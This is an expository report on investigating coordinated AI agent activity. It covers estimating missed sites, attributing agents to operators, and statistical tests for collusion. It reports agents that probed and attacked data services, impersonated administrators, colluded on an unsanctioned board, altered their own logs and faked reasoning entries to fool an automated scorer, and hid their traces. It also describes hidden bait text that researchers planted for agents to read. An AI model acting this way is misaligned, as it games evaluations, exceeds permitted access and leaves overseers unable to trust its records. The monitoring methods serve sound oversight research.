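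The overlap between two lists can give a rough estimate of how many sites both searches missed. Suppose 15 of Yoon's 18 sites were also among the other group's 23. That group would have found 15/18, or 83%, of the sites on Yoon's list. If it found the same share of all sites, the total would be 23/0.83, or about 28, which is two more than the 26 on the combined lists. With only 9 sites in common, the combined lists would have 32 sites and the estimated total would be 46, so both searches would have missed about 14.

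Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. It requires two independent searches, but the searches for agents were not independent because many investigators started from the same wiki data and looked for the same strings. They would tend to find and miss the same sites, which makes the estimate too low.

### Which agents a search can find

Searches like these find agents that write readable text on sites with public logs. Searching for the words in a message won't find it if it is compressed, even if it is public, so a phrase from the education data would not have led anyone to the pages where the agents had stored the data. Agents that exchange messages on a private service may leave nothing to search.

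The wiki agents were also unusually easy to connect with a company, since about half of their names referred to OpenAI. Such names can distort comparisons between companies. Suppose two companies each have 100 groups of colluding agents, and outsiders find 30% of the groups that use their company's name but only 3% of those that don't. If all of the first company's groups use its name and none of the second's do, outsiders will find 30 groups from the first company and 3 from the second. The first company will seem to have ten times as many colluding groups, even though both have 100.

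Searching for known strings also tends to turn up more of the same agents. Wiedermann-Möller told Axios that the German wiki "could be like one island", and agents elsewhere may use none of the same phrases. To find them, an investigator can instead look for patterns of activity, such as a sudden run of edits on a dormant wiki.

Another approach is to monitor a public service that unrelated agents use. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* describes records from a free service that scans suspicious web addresses and publishes the results. Researchers had already used these records to find activity they tied to OpenAI's agents. In the autumn of 2026, Swarmchasers used them to find agents running on Tencent Cloud, the Chinese technology company's hosting service. Both findings depended on the service making its scans public.

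### When the agents read the report

The Tencent Cloud agents were still active when Swarmchasers published their first findings. Between 28 September and 8 October, the group recorded more than 2,600 attempts to get information from Amap, a navigation service owned by Tencent's rival Alibaba. A typical task was finding which entrance most visitors to a zoo used. According to Infobae's *Una flota de agentes de IA vinculada a Tencent recorrió los mapas* (2026), Swarmchasers called the agents a "fleet" rather than a "swarm" because they worked in parallel without any sign of communicating. The case is therefore not an example of collusion, but it shows how an investigation can affect the agents it studies.

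Swarmchasers published a preliminary report on 4 October and then noticed an agent using the word "fleet". NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't* explains that they took this as a sign that agents had read the report. They added text, hidden from human readers, that invited agents to send questions to an inbox. TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’* reports that this bait text contained inaccurate claims, including that the service had already helped agents retrieve information. Rowan Howard-Jones, who set up the inbox, found about ten messages the next day, according to Infobae's *Agentes de IA chinos se unieron al grupo de agentes de IA* (2026).

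Before the report became public on 4 October, an unusual word shared by two agents would have been some evidence of contact between them. After that, both agents might simply have picked up the word from the report.

The bait was a larger intervention. An agent that expects help may keep trying after it would otherwise have given up, and a shared inbox gives a common source of answers to agents that had been working separately. If the researchers passed one agent's findings to another, they would create the kind of coordination an investigator is looking for. The exchanges became part of the agents' work. One agent thanked the researchers for their help after confirming that six location labels matched results it had obtained independently.

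The replies had some value as evidence. When agents named the services they had tried to use, their answers matched what the researchers had already observed. But an agent's denial of coordination adds little, because the agent may know nothing about other agents' sessions. A New York Times reporter, whom the researchers had invited to send questions, addressed the agents as a fleet. One replied that it was a single assistant answering a factual question for a user and had taken part in no coordinated action. The same agent identified itself as Anthropic's Claude, which the researchers thought unlikely. Tencent's own review found no evidence of coordination, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*.

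Analysts can limit the damage by separating the data into the periods before publication, between publication and the bait, and after the bait. Dates alone are too coarse for that in this case, because 1,810 of the 2,048 Amap scans that Tom's Hardware reports through 4 October took place on 4 October, the day the preliminary report came out. The researchers would need the hour of publication to know which scans the report could have influenced.

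The reason the activity ended is also unclear. The last recorded attempt was on 8 October, and a person close to Tencent confirmed that the experiment had finished. It may have finished on schedule, or Tencent may have ended it because of the publicity.

The agents had left DseWiki two months before the investigators published their report, so it could not have affected what the agents wrote there. But it could have affected later posts on the same sites. *The 2026 wiki swarm*, another page on the openly editable site, claims that agents from other cloud providers began using the same boards after the disclosure. Even if that claim is wrong, an investigator should analyse posts from after 4 September separately.

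A less intrusive way to test whether agents are reading a report is to put a different invented phrase on each page. If an agent later uses one of the phrases, it probably read the page containing it. This test offers the agents no help, but it still changes what they read, so the investigator should first save enough undisturbed activity to serve as a baseline.

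## Working out who runs the agents

Attribution means inferring which system produced a trace and which organisation ran it. An investigator can split it into four questions: whether the author was an AI or a person, how many agents there were, which model they used, and which organisation ran them. Answering one question does not settle the others. For example, a student could rent machines from Microsoft, run an OpenAI model on them and have one agent post under fifty names. An investigator could identify the model correctly and still wrongly conclude that there were fifty agents and that Microsoft ran them.

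### An AI or a person

Researchers got a large test of the first question from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents only that opened in January 2026. People own the agents and can tell them what to post, and for a time a security flaw let people post as any agent. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to try to separate the agents' own posts from those that people had prompted. Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals to check the site. Li reasoned that an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, while a person's prompts would come at irregular times.

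The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. An agent whose posts are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours apart has an average gap of 4 hours and a standard deviation of about 0.7 hours, so its coefficient is 0.18. A person whose posts are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours apart has the same average gap but a coefficient of 1.44.

Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and values above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts that posted at least five times in two weeks, 15.3% were below 0.5 and 54.8% were above 1. The remaining accounts, 82% of the total, had posted too rarely to classify.

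Li had no accounts whose true status was known, so the main check was an outage. After a security breach, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours by Li's count, although the start and end times in the study are about 68 hours apart. The site then reset every agent's login. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and concludes that human-operated accounts came back first. Elsewhere, the study contradicts this by attributing a rise in regular posting after the restart to scheduled agents resuming before people did. If every agent needed a person to reconnect it, the order of return is also poor evidence of who was behind the posts.

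Regular timing is good evidence of automation, since hardly anyone posts exactly on the hour, day and night, for a week. *Autoreflection* (2026) accepts this but argues that irregular timing is much weaker evidence that a person is posting. An agent may reply to a mention between scheduled checks, hit a usage limit or stop because its owner's laptop shut down. It may also check the site and choose not to post.

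The measure can fail simply because an agent doesn't post every time it checks the site. If an agent checks on a perfectly regular schedule, with no person involved, and posts each time with probability p, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − p). An agent that posts at a quarter of its checks has a coefficient of 0.87. It would have to post at more than three-quarters of them to fall below Li's threshold of 0.5.

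One interruption can have a larger effect. Nine gaps of 4 hours and one of 44 hours have an average of 8 hours and a standard deviation of 12, which gives a coefficient of variation of 1.5. A perfectly regular agent that had one outage would therefore look human unless the analyst removed that gap first. People can also affect an agent's timing without telling it what to write. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports scheduling its Moltbook agents to run every 20 minutes, but restarting some sessions by hand when the agents hit technical limits.

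*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined the 100 most active Moltbook accounts that were still running at the end of a 40-day period. Ninety-nine had irregular timing, with a coefficient of at least 0.7, yet their median gaps were under four minutes. The busiest account made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person could do by hand. An investigator should therefore look at speed as well as regularity. The result does not show how many accounts Li misclassified, because Li used only posts, while this study counted posts and comments together.

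Neither measure shows who chose the words, because a person can write posts in advance and have a script publish them. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), another study of Moltbook, does not determine who did, and limits its conclusions to text that looks agent-written.

### How many agents

Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents. Li cites a finding by the security company Wiz that about 17,000 human accounts operated them, or 88 agents per account. A count of names or profiles can therefore greatly overstate the number of independent participants.

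Timing can reveal that several accounts share an operator. Four Moltbook accounts wrote about 32% of the comments Li collected up to 5 February. When more than one commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, as if a script were posting from each account in turn. Li concludes that one person controlled all four. But their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, and Li concedes that this could mean several operators, or one operator using varied prompts.

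Writing style may also help. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) trained a program to identify which of 50 authors had written a text. It was right 89.6% of the time on Moltbook, compared with 45.8% on Reddit, where the authors are mostly people. An investigator could use such a program to find names that belong to the same agent. It would probably work less well on the German wiki, where the agents had similar tasks and may have shared a model and instructions. Thousands of such agents could write so much alike that the program would identify them as one.

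### The wiki evidence, item by item

The investigators who found the wiki agents relied on five main pieces of evidence to connect them with OpenAI. Each has an alternative explanation in which OpenAI did not run the agents.

**Self-chosen names.** About half the agents' names referred to OpenAI, including "OpenAIJul3Watcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". Many also contained words from the agent's task, and a prankster would have little reason to invent thousands of such names. But an outside developer's agents might choose the same names if they ran on an OpenAI model, and models can be wrong about which company made them. The names are therefore modest evidence that the agents ran on an OpenAI model, but only weak evidence that OpenAI was running them.

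collusion.wiki traces 98.5% of about 17,000 edits on DseWiki to addresses in Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI uses Azure to train and run its models, and the investigators say it relies on Azure more than any other leading AI company does. The addresses therefore point to OpenAI more than to a rival AI company, but they do little to distinguish OpenAI from Azure's many other customers.

**Requests from OpenAI's fetch tool.** OpenAI publishes the addresses used by ChatGPT-User, a tool that opens web pages for its models on demand. The investigators counted 380,901 requests from these addresses in June, or about 12,700 a day. Some may have come from ordinary ChatGPT users, and the count for a month before the agents arrived would show roughly how many. The timing of the requests is more informative than the total, because the fetch tool usually requested a page within minutes of an edit to it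 from an Azure address. This pattern is hard to fake, because the wiki sends each page back to the address that requested it. It is strong evidence that the agents used OpenAI's technology, but an outside developer using OpenAI's models could have produced it too.

**Visits from OpenAI's offices.** From 21 June, visitors from 13 new addresses in blocks registered to OpenAI browsed the wiki as a person would. The investigators attributed another 42 addresses to employees because visitors from those addresses behaved very similarly. The registry entries are strong evidence that somebody on OpenAI's network looked at the pages. The attribution of the other 42 is less certain, because anyone following the same links might browse similarly. Employees might have visited because they had heard that somebody else's agents were using the company's name.

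**The stop a day later.** The agents stopped editing on 22 June, which suggests that someone at OpenAI could switch them off. The wiki's moderator was deleting pages at the time, but that is unlikely to be why they stopped. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that used a public web-scanning service to look up many of the same data sources. Their activity collapsed on the same day, and the moderator had no control over that service. Either a test that ended on schedule or a decision by OpenAI to cut off a customer who was misusing its models would explain both stops.

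### Combining the items

Likelihood ratios show how far these items can distinguish OpenAI from another organisation. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose one in five of the other organisations able to run so many agents would use OpenAI's models. Suppose also that names referring to OpenAI and requests from its fetch tool appear whenever agents use those models, and never otherwise. Each of these two signs is then certain to appear if OpenAI ran the agents and has a 20% chance of appearing if another organisation did, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.2 = 5.

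Multiplying the two ratios gives 25, which is wrong because both items have the same cause, the use of an OpenAI model. Once we know from the names that the agents use an OpenAI model, the fetch requests are certain under both explanations and add nothing. The correct combined ratio is 5, and further signs of an OpenAI model would not raise it.

The stop is a different kind of evidence. Suppose it had a 50% chance of following the visits within a day if OpenAI ran the agents, and a 2.5% chance otherwise, by coincidence. Its ratio is then 20. If the odds that OpenAI ran the agents were 1 to 4 before any of this evidence, they become:

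1/4 × 5 × 20 = 25, or 25 to 1

That is a probability of 96%. Counting the names and the fetch requests separately would have given 125 to 1, or more than 99%.

Even 96% is too high if OpenAI might have cut off a customer. In this example, every organisation still suspected after the evidence from the names uses OpenAI's models, so OpenAI may have been able to stop that organisation's agents too. If that raises the chance of a stop when a customer runs the agents from 2.5% to 25%, the ratio for the stop falls from 20 to 2. The final odds that OpenAI ran the agents are then 2.5 to 1, or about 71%. The public evidence that the agents used OpenAI's technology was therefore stronger than the evidence that OpenAI ran them.

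### Why the investigators thought the deployment was internal

The investigators had further reasons to think that OpenAI was running the agents itself. Apart from the visits and the stop, these reasons depend on ruling out alternatives.

The investigators first considered Codex, OpenAI's coding service, which gives customers machines in the cloud. An operation of this size would have needed to start machines automatically, and Codex customers cannot do that. This rules out Codex, but collusion.wiki acknowledges that the operator could still be a customer who ran OpenAI's models on their own Azure machines.

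The remaining arguments are meant to exclude those customers. Running agents under 3,700 names for six weeks would be unusual and expensive for anyone outside an AI company. The agents' tasks looked like material for training or testing a model, but the investigators could not find them in any public test. Finally, the agents tried to exploit security weaknesses and impersonate an administrator. OpenAI's safeguards for outside users would probably have blocked at least one of those attempts.

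Elimination works only if the list of alternatives is complete. A contractor that built tests for OpenAI might have had a large budget, unpublished tasks and access to models without the usual safeguards, so none of the three arguments would exclude it. OpenAI employees might also have inspected the contractor's work and told it to stop, so the visits and the stop would not exclude it either. Ruling it out would require something like billing records, which outsiders could not see.

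### What OpenAI confirmed and disputed

OpenAI's first response neither confirmed nor denied that the agents were its own. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, which summarises the Reuters story, the company said it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not been allowed to review. It denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It also said the German activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach, and it disputed a security researcher's description of the activity as attempted hacking.

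The Indian Express's *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026) quotes a public statement OpenAI made on 5 September, the day after the story appeared. The statement refers to the "wiki incident", in which "our agents wrote to several internet sites". A company has little reason to falsely claim responsibility for an embarrassing incident, so this admission is much stronger evidence than any of the five items. It shows that OpenAI ran the agents and makes it very unlikely that humans wrote most of the posts.

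Nolan notes that OpenAI did not say in its statement what it had known about the wiki or when it found out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) adds that the company did not immediately answer a request for those details. When investigators found traces on at least ten more sites, OpenAI told Reuters that it had "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face" (The Indian Express, 2026). That reply does not establish which of the sites its agents had used.

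Press accounts also disagree about whether the wiki agents attacked Hugging Face. The Indian Express' first article reports that the researchers thought a different model was responsible, while its later article treats the two groups as the same. collusion.wiki describes them as distinct groups of agents, which is a narrower claim than the first article's because separate groups can run on the same model.

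### Known hosting, unknown model

The agents that searched Alibaba's maps from Tencent Cloud left clearer evidence about their machines than about their model. TechRadar reports that the researchers traced all 17 message inboxes they inspected to Tencent Cloud servers in Hong Kong. Every direct request they observed from the agents' machines had passed through the same relay, named "hysandbox-ats". This suggests a single operator, because unrelated cloud customers would not normally route their traffic through the same relay.

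The researchers could not identify the model. The "hy" might stand for Hunyuan, Tencent's own family of models, but a machine's name doesn't prove which model runs on it. A person familiar with Tencent's work told the researchers that the agents came from evaluations of third-party models and that Hunyuan was not involved. Tencent attributed the activity to external model testing and acknowledged that some agents had browsed in unintended ways. Its internal review found no confirmed intrusion into outside systems.

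Tencent's account makes it more likely that Tencent ran the agents, but it does not name the models. One agent claimed to be Anthropic's Claude, which the researchers doubted. That claim is less surprising if Tencent was testing other companies' models, but a model can also pick up another model's name from its training data. The wiki agents had read pages through a tool that OpenAI runs from published addresses. The findings TechRadar describes include no comparable link to a model's developer.

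### Linking new traces to a known operator

Once a company has confirmed that one set of traces came from its agents, investigators can look for similar traces elsewhere. In a study published by the research organisation Transluce, Cable and colleagues found three attempts in May and June to break into public data services. They linked two of the attempts to the confirmed wiki agents through shared targets, tactics and timing. They did not make the same direct link for the third, which targeted a digital library at the University of New Mexico.

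They were fairly confident that agents had used the scanning service since 6 March 2026. They also found bursts of simpler searches from November 2025, but were less sure that the same agents had made them.

Shared tactics are the weakest evidence for such a link. In the autumn, the agents on Tencent Cloud used the same scanning service in a similar way, although nothing else connects them with OpenAI. Shared targets are more informative when they are obscure, because few unrelated agents would look for the same table of local health statistics in the same week. In the Australian case, evidence from outside the data also supported the link. On the day Cable and colleagues published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement.

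The security company Asymmetric Security then spent 48 hours searching public data for related activity. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Rogue Agents Investigation* on 1 October. They are more confident in some findings than in others.

| Question | What Majid and colleagues concluded |
|---|---|
| Did agents reach test versions of official websites? | Yes, and some requests returned data, all of it publicly available as far as they know |
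| Did agents find exposed files on a climate data site? | They tried, with no evidence that they succeeded |
| Did agents extract extra records from a US Department of Education service? | They tried, but the investigators did not verify any success |
| Did agents reach sensitive data anywhere? | Public records cannot rule it out, because some are erased or inaccessible |

News reports blurred some of these distinctions. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reported that agents had accessed data from 55 websites, while The Indian Express (2026) reported that they had probed 55. A probe may return nothing, so "probed" is the weaker claim.

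The records may be missing because the agents hid their activity on purpose. From 14 June they created private accounts on the scanning service, which made their later scans harder for outsiders to see. But they may have created the accounts for the extra features that accounts on scanning services unlock. The agents also moved data through a notification service that deletes messages after 12 hours by default, so those records would have disappeared whatever the agents intended.

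Pippa Thompson, a co-founder of Asymmetric Security, told the Financial Times that the agents may have been deliberately covering their tracks. Asymmetric could not establish whether the agents meant to hide or were only working around the limits of a test, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*. The investigators said access to the agents' reasoning could help settle the question. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the activity involved "routine research tasks".

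### What internal records showed about motive

The three outside researchers whom OpenAI let in after the July attack on Hugging Face did see such reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at the company. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' chain of thought. From these they estimated that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They could also identify the models involved as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal model. Someone without this access would have had no public model to compare the unreleased one with.

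The agents were taking a test of their ability to exploit software flaws, and their transcripts suggested that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. OpenAI had mistakenly given many of them impossible tasks, and within hours of setting up the board the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers anyway. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. From outside, the obvious motive was to steal the answers, because Hugging Face hosted private data that might have been relevant to the test.

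This mistaken belief also explains why at least 20% of the agents in the researchers' data showed a clear interest in altering records of their own actions. In every case Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, though an outsider who found altered logs might reasonably have concluded that the agents were hiding from people. The agents that Asymmetric Security studied may have had other motives, but concealment alone is weak evidence of whom an agent is trying to deceive.

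The reasoning text also showed that the agents recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test but would give the others useful information. A public log might have recorded these experiments as ordinary failures.

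An agent's written reasoning in these records may not reflect what drove its behaviour. Agents had successfully faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, although all the faking they saw was on a small scale. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the published account, but Wijk and colleagues report that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

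## Testing posts and interaction records for coordination

Knowing who ran a group of agents does not show whether the agents coordinated, since one company's agents may work side by side without exchanging anything. Reading posts can reveal an exchange, but the 3,700 names on the German wiki form about 6.8 million pairs of accounts, too many to compare by eye. Researchers who study propaganda campaigns on social media have the same problem. Their main tool is the coordination network, which links accounts that behave unusually alike.

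### Building a coordination network

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out the general method. With a null model added, it has six steps:

1. Decide what coordinating accounts would have in common, such as links, phrases or posting times, and drop accounts with too few posts to judge.
2. Link each account to every feature it used.
3. Give rare features more weight than common ones.
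4. Compute how similar each pair of accounts is.
5. Keep the pairs that are more similar than a null model predicts.
6. Group the accounts that remain linked, and read samples of their posts.

A common weighting scheme multiplies the number of times an account used a feature by ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used it. The similarity of two accounts is then the cosine between their lists of weighted counts. It is 0 if they share no features and 1 if they use the same features in the same proportions.

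Suppose 1,000 agents post links, and A, B and C post two each. All three post a government table that 500 agents have used, which has a weight of ln(1 + 1,000/500) = 1.1. A and B also post an obscure page that only four agents have used, which has a weight of ln(1 + 1,000/4) = 5.5. C's other link is just as rare, but neither A nor B posts it. A and B have a similarity of 1. A and C share one of their two links, but their similarity is only 1.1²/(1.1² + 5.5²) = 0.04, compared with 0.5 without the weights.

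The network can find accounts that match without showing why they do. In tweets from around the 2018 US midterm elections, Pacheco and colleagues looked for accounts that posted the same hashtags in the same order on the same day. The largest group on one day had 404 accounts that had all tweeted through the same gun-control app. The app is enough to explain why their posts matched, and a shared prompt could similarly explain matching posts by agents. Pacheco and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not reveal the intent or mechanism behind coordination.

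The last step is therefore to read the posts. A reader who knows that the software flagged a group may see coordination in anything the group wrote, so the sample should mix in posts from unflagged accounts, all unlabeled.

### Comparing similarity with chance

In several of their case studies, Pacheco and colleagues kept only the most similar pairs of accounts, such as the top 0.5%. A rule like this always keeps some pairs, even if every account acted independently. Pacheco and colleagues left null models to later work.

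In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) list every use of a link, hashtag or retweeted post as a row containing an account and an item, then build their null model by shuffling the items among the rows. The shuffle preserves each account's activity and each item's popularity but removes any connection between particular accounts and particular items. In practice, they approximate the full shuffle by random sampling. The p-value for a pair of accounts is the probability, under the null model, of a similarity at least as high as the one observed.

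Correcting for chance overlap can reverse a conclusion about coordination. In data on a Cuban propaganda campaign, two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair, which makes coordination plausible, but above 0.9 for the more active pair, because very active accounts use so many popular hashtags that they overlap heavily by chance. For two equally active accounts, the similarity typically expected by chance rises from about 0.2 at ten hashtag uses each to above 0.9 at 500.

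A low p-value for one pair is weak evidence of coordination when there are millions of pairs. With 6.8 million independent pairs, about 68,000 would have a p-value below 0.01 by chance. Silva and colleagues therefore combine the evidence by multiplying an account's p-values across types of feature and across partners. They use the product to rank accounts, but it isn't a probability because neither features nor partners are independent. On nine sets of accounts that platforms had labelled, a campaign account ranked as more suspicious than an ordinary one about 75% of the time on average. The ranking was essentially perfect for one Venezuelan campaign and worse than guessing for one Iranian campaign.

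Silva and colleagues also warn that their null model ignores topics, so shared interests can look like coordination. An investigator studying agents should therefore shuffle links only among agents working on the same task.

### Why finding a cluster is not enough

Tests of timing also need a null model, and choosing one is harder. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) measured how soon after one another accounts acted on the same item in 26 labelled campaigns. They then randomised the times in four ways, each attributing different timing patterns to chance. They used the results to predict how often a fast statistical test should detect each campaign. Each case in the table covers one campaign and either one type of action, such as sharing links, or all types together.

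| Timing patterns the null model attributes to chance | Cases where detection should be easy |
|---|---|
| The overall period in which accounts took that type of action | 84% |
| Each account's own active period | 81% |
| Each account's usual hours | 54% |
| The rise and fall of attention to each item | 36% |

A null model that accounts for more of the timing leads to fewer false suspicions, but it can also explain away real coordination. The simplest null models recovered the campaigns best. Iannucci and colleagues suspect this is partly due to how researchers collected the data, because the ordinary accounts in the comparison had at most 100 posts each, all from dates when the campaign was active. For the wiki agents, a null model would have to preserve the start times of the timed questions, since agents facing the same deadline would post at about the same time even without coordinating.

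A tight cluster is not evidence of coordination by itself, either. In 31 cases under the simplest null model, detection should have been hard or impossible. A standard search found a significantly dense cluster in 28 of them, but only four of those clusters contained more of the campaign's accounts than a random selection would.

Whether a group is detectable at all depends heavily on its size. Iannucci and colleagues give each pair of accounts a score of −ln p − 1, which averages 0 for independent pairs. Suppose k of n accounts coordinate, and their pairs have an average score of μ. A fast test can detect that such a group exists when μ exceeds the smaller of these two values:

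√n / (k − 1) and √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1))

With 3,000 accounts, a group of 30 needs an average score of about 1.9 to be detectable, which corresponds to a typical p-value of 0.06 for each pair. A group of 300 needs an average score of only about 0.05, which corresponds to a typical p-value of 0.35, compared with 0.37 for independent pairs. So a large group can be detectable even when no single pair looks suspicious. The formulas assume a single uniform group and independent p-values. Detecting that a group exists is also easier than identifying its members.

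In theory, combining M independent types of trace with equally strong signals reduces the required score by a factor of √M, so four types would halve it. The gain was smaller in practice. Iannucci and colleagues examined seven types of action, but the average pair of accounts had only 1.34 of them in common.

### Networks of language-model agents

These methods come from research on human and automated accounts, and language-model agents make the common-cause problem worse. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network of 50 agents. They told ten to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag, and the other 40 behaved as ordinary users. In one version, the ten campaigners did not know who their teammates were. In another they did, and in a third they also met regularly to agree on a strategy.

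| Setting | Similarity of campaigners' re-shares | Similarity of campaigners' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Shared goal only | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| Known teammates | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| Joint strategy | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary agents, for comparison | 0.11 | 0.61 to 0.63 |

A shared goal accounts for most of the difference between the campaigners and ordinary agents. Explicit planning raised the similarity of re-shares by only 0.07 and of posts by 0.02. An investigator who used ordinary agents as the baseline would therefore find strong signs of coordination even among campaigners who had agreed on nothing. The shared-goal figures do not isolate the effect of the goal, because those campaigners could also see and re-share one another's posts. A better baseline would be agents that had the same instructions but could not see each other.

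On a public site, deletions can provide a rough baseline for how often agents give the same answer without having read it there. If later agents gave an answer much more often while it was visible on a wiki than after a moderator deleted it, a shared model or prompt would not explain the difference. The comparison would be weaker if agents could still find the deleted answer in backup pages or edit histories.

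Researchers have also begun to apply coordination analysis to Moltbook. *MoltGraph* (2026) is a dataset that tracks Moltbook's network over time so that others can test detection methods. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites a finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that coordinated activity there comes in concentrated bursts. But agents that wake on the same schedule would also post in bursts, even without coordinating, so the null model should keep wake-up times fixed.

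### How a permutation test works

A permutation test builds its null model by reshuffling the real records. The investigator chooses a statistic, such as the share of same-page edit pairs that come from two different agents, and computes it for the real data. The investigator then repeatedly shuffles the agents' names among the edits, leaving everything else in place, and recomputes the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as extreme as the real one.

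Suppose agents A and B make two edits each, and each of two pages receives one edit from both. Every same-page pair is cross-agent, which looks like perfect coordination. But there are only six ways to assign two A's and two B's to the four edits:

| Page 1 | Page 2 | Cross-agent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A, B | 2 of 2 |
| A, B | B, A | 2 of 2 |
| B, A | A, B | 2 of 2 |
| B, A | B, A | 2 of 2 |
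| A, A | B, B | 0 of 2 |
| B, B | A, A | 0 of 2 |

Four of the six labellings give the observed result, so p = 4/6 = 0.67. The pattern is no evidence of coordination.

Real data sets have too many labellings to list, so the investigator draws m random shuffles and counts how many, b, are at least as extreme as the real data. The p-value is then (b + 1)/(m + 1). With 2,000 shuffles it can't fall below 1/2,001, or about 0.0005, however strong the pattern.

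The test is valid only if the names would be interchangeable without coordination. If A was active only in May and B only in June, a shuffle that assigns A edits in June creates a record that could not have occurred. Shuffling only within each day or task avoids this.

Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. An investigator who tests new data from a live site every day and raises the alarm at the first p-value below 0.05 has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy in which the investigator multiplies likelihood ratios together as evidence arrives and raises the alarm only if the product reaches 20. If there is no collusion, the probability that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however long the monitoring lasts. This guarantee holds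 only if the null model is accurate and each new ratio takes account of the evidence before it.

### The statistical analysis of the wiki data

Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, applied a permutation test to the released wiki data. The first attempt erroneously gave a p-value of about 0.0005 for coordination between agents, which fitted what the wiki investigators had described.

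Murtuza's list of pairs of edits made close together on the same page included only pairs by different agents, so all 2,286,667 pairs were cross-agent before the test began. Shuffling the names could only turn some of them into same-agent pairs, so the real data were bound to score higher than the shuffles. The p-value was the lowest that 2,000 shuffles can give. Murtuza noticed the problem because the number of cross-agent pairs equalled the total number of pairs.

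A small example shows how this kind of filtering creates a result. Suppose A and B each make two edits to a single page. Four of the six pairs of edits are cross-agent however the names are shuffled, so p = 1. If the investigator first discards the two same-agent pairs, all four remaining pairs are cross-agent. Only two of the six possible labellings reproduce that, so p falls to 0.33. Filtering alone caused this drop, and with thousands of edits it would push p to its minimum.

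For the corrected test, Murtuza listed pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours, regardless of who made them. Of the 27,162 pairs, 24,052 (88.55%) were cross-agent. The real data had significantly more same-agent pairs than the shuffled data, the opposite of the pattern expected from coordination. Yet 4,320 of 13,692 revisions (31.6%) contained the vocabulary of messages that agents were relaying to each other.

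These results are compatible because 88.55% is a low share for a test covering 606 agents. If all of them had been equally active, more than 99% of randomly matched pairs would have been cross-agent, and only about 40 of the 27,162 pairs would have come from a single agent. The real data had 3,110 single-agent pairs. Murtuza's explanation is that agents often made several edits in a row to a page they were already working on, especially when building long lists of links. Shuffling names across the whole period breaks up those sessions, so the test mainly detects that agents worked in sessions.

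The test also doesn't detect reading. If one agent posts an answer and twenty others read it without editing the page, the message has worked but produced no cross-agent pair. The 24-hour window is very long, given that some of the agents' questions had to be answered in about a minute. The test also left out more than half of the revisions, because Murtuza excluded eight very busy general pages, one of them probably the wiki's front page, and all agents with fewer than five edits. The result is therefore weak evidence against coordination, and the messages are much better evidence that it happened.

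A better test would keep each agent's editing session intact and shuffle whole sessions among pages that agents with the same task were using. It could then measure whether an answer posted under one name reappeared under another within minutes. The test would still treat each name as a separate agent, which the wiki data can't confirm.

### Other errors in the analysis

Murtuza reports three further kinds of error, all of which could affect other studies of agents' records.

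The first version gave each revision only one behavioural label, based on the first rule it matched. A broad rule for coordination came early in the order and matched most of the revisions, so four rarer kinds of behaviour had a count of zero. The corrected version allows several labels per revision.

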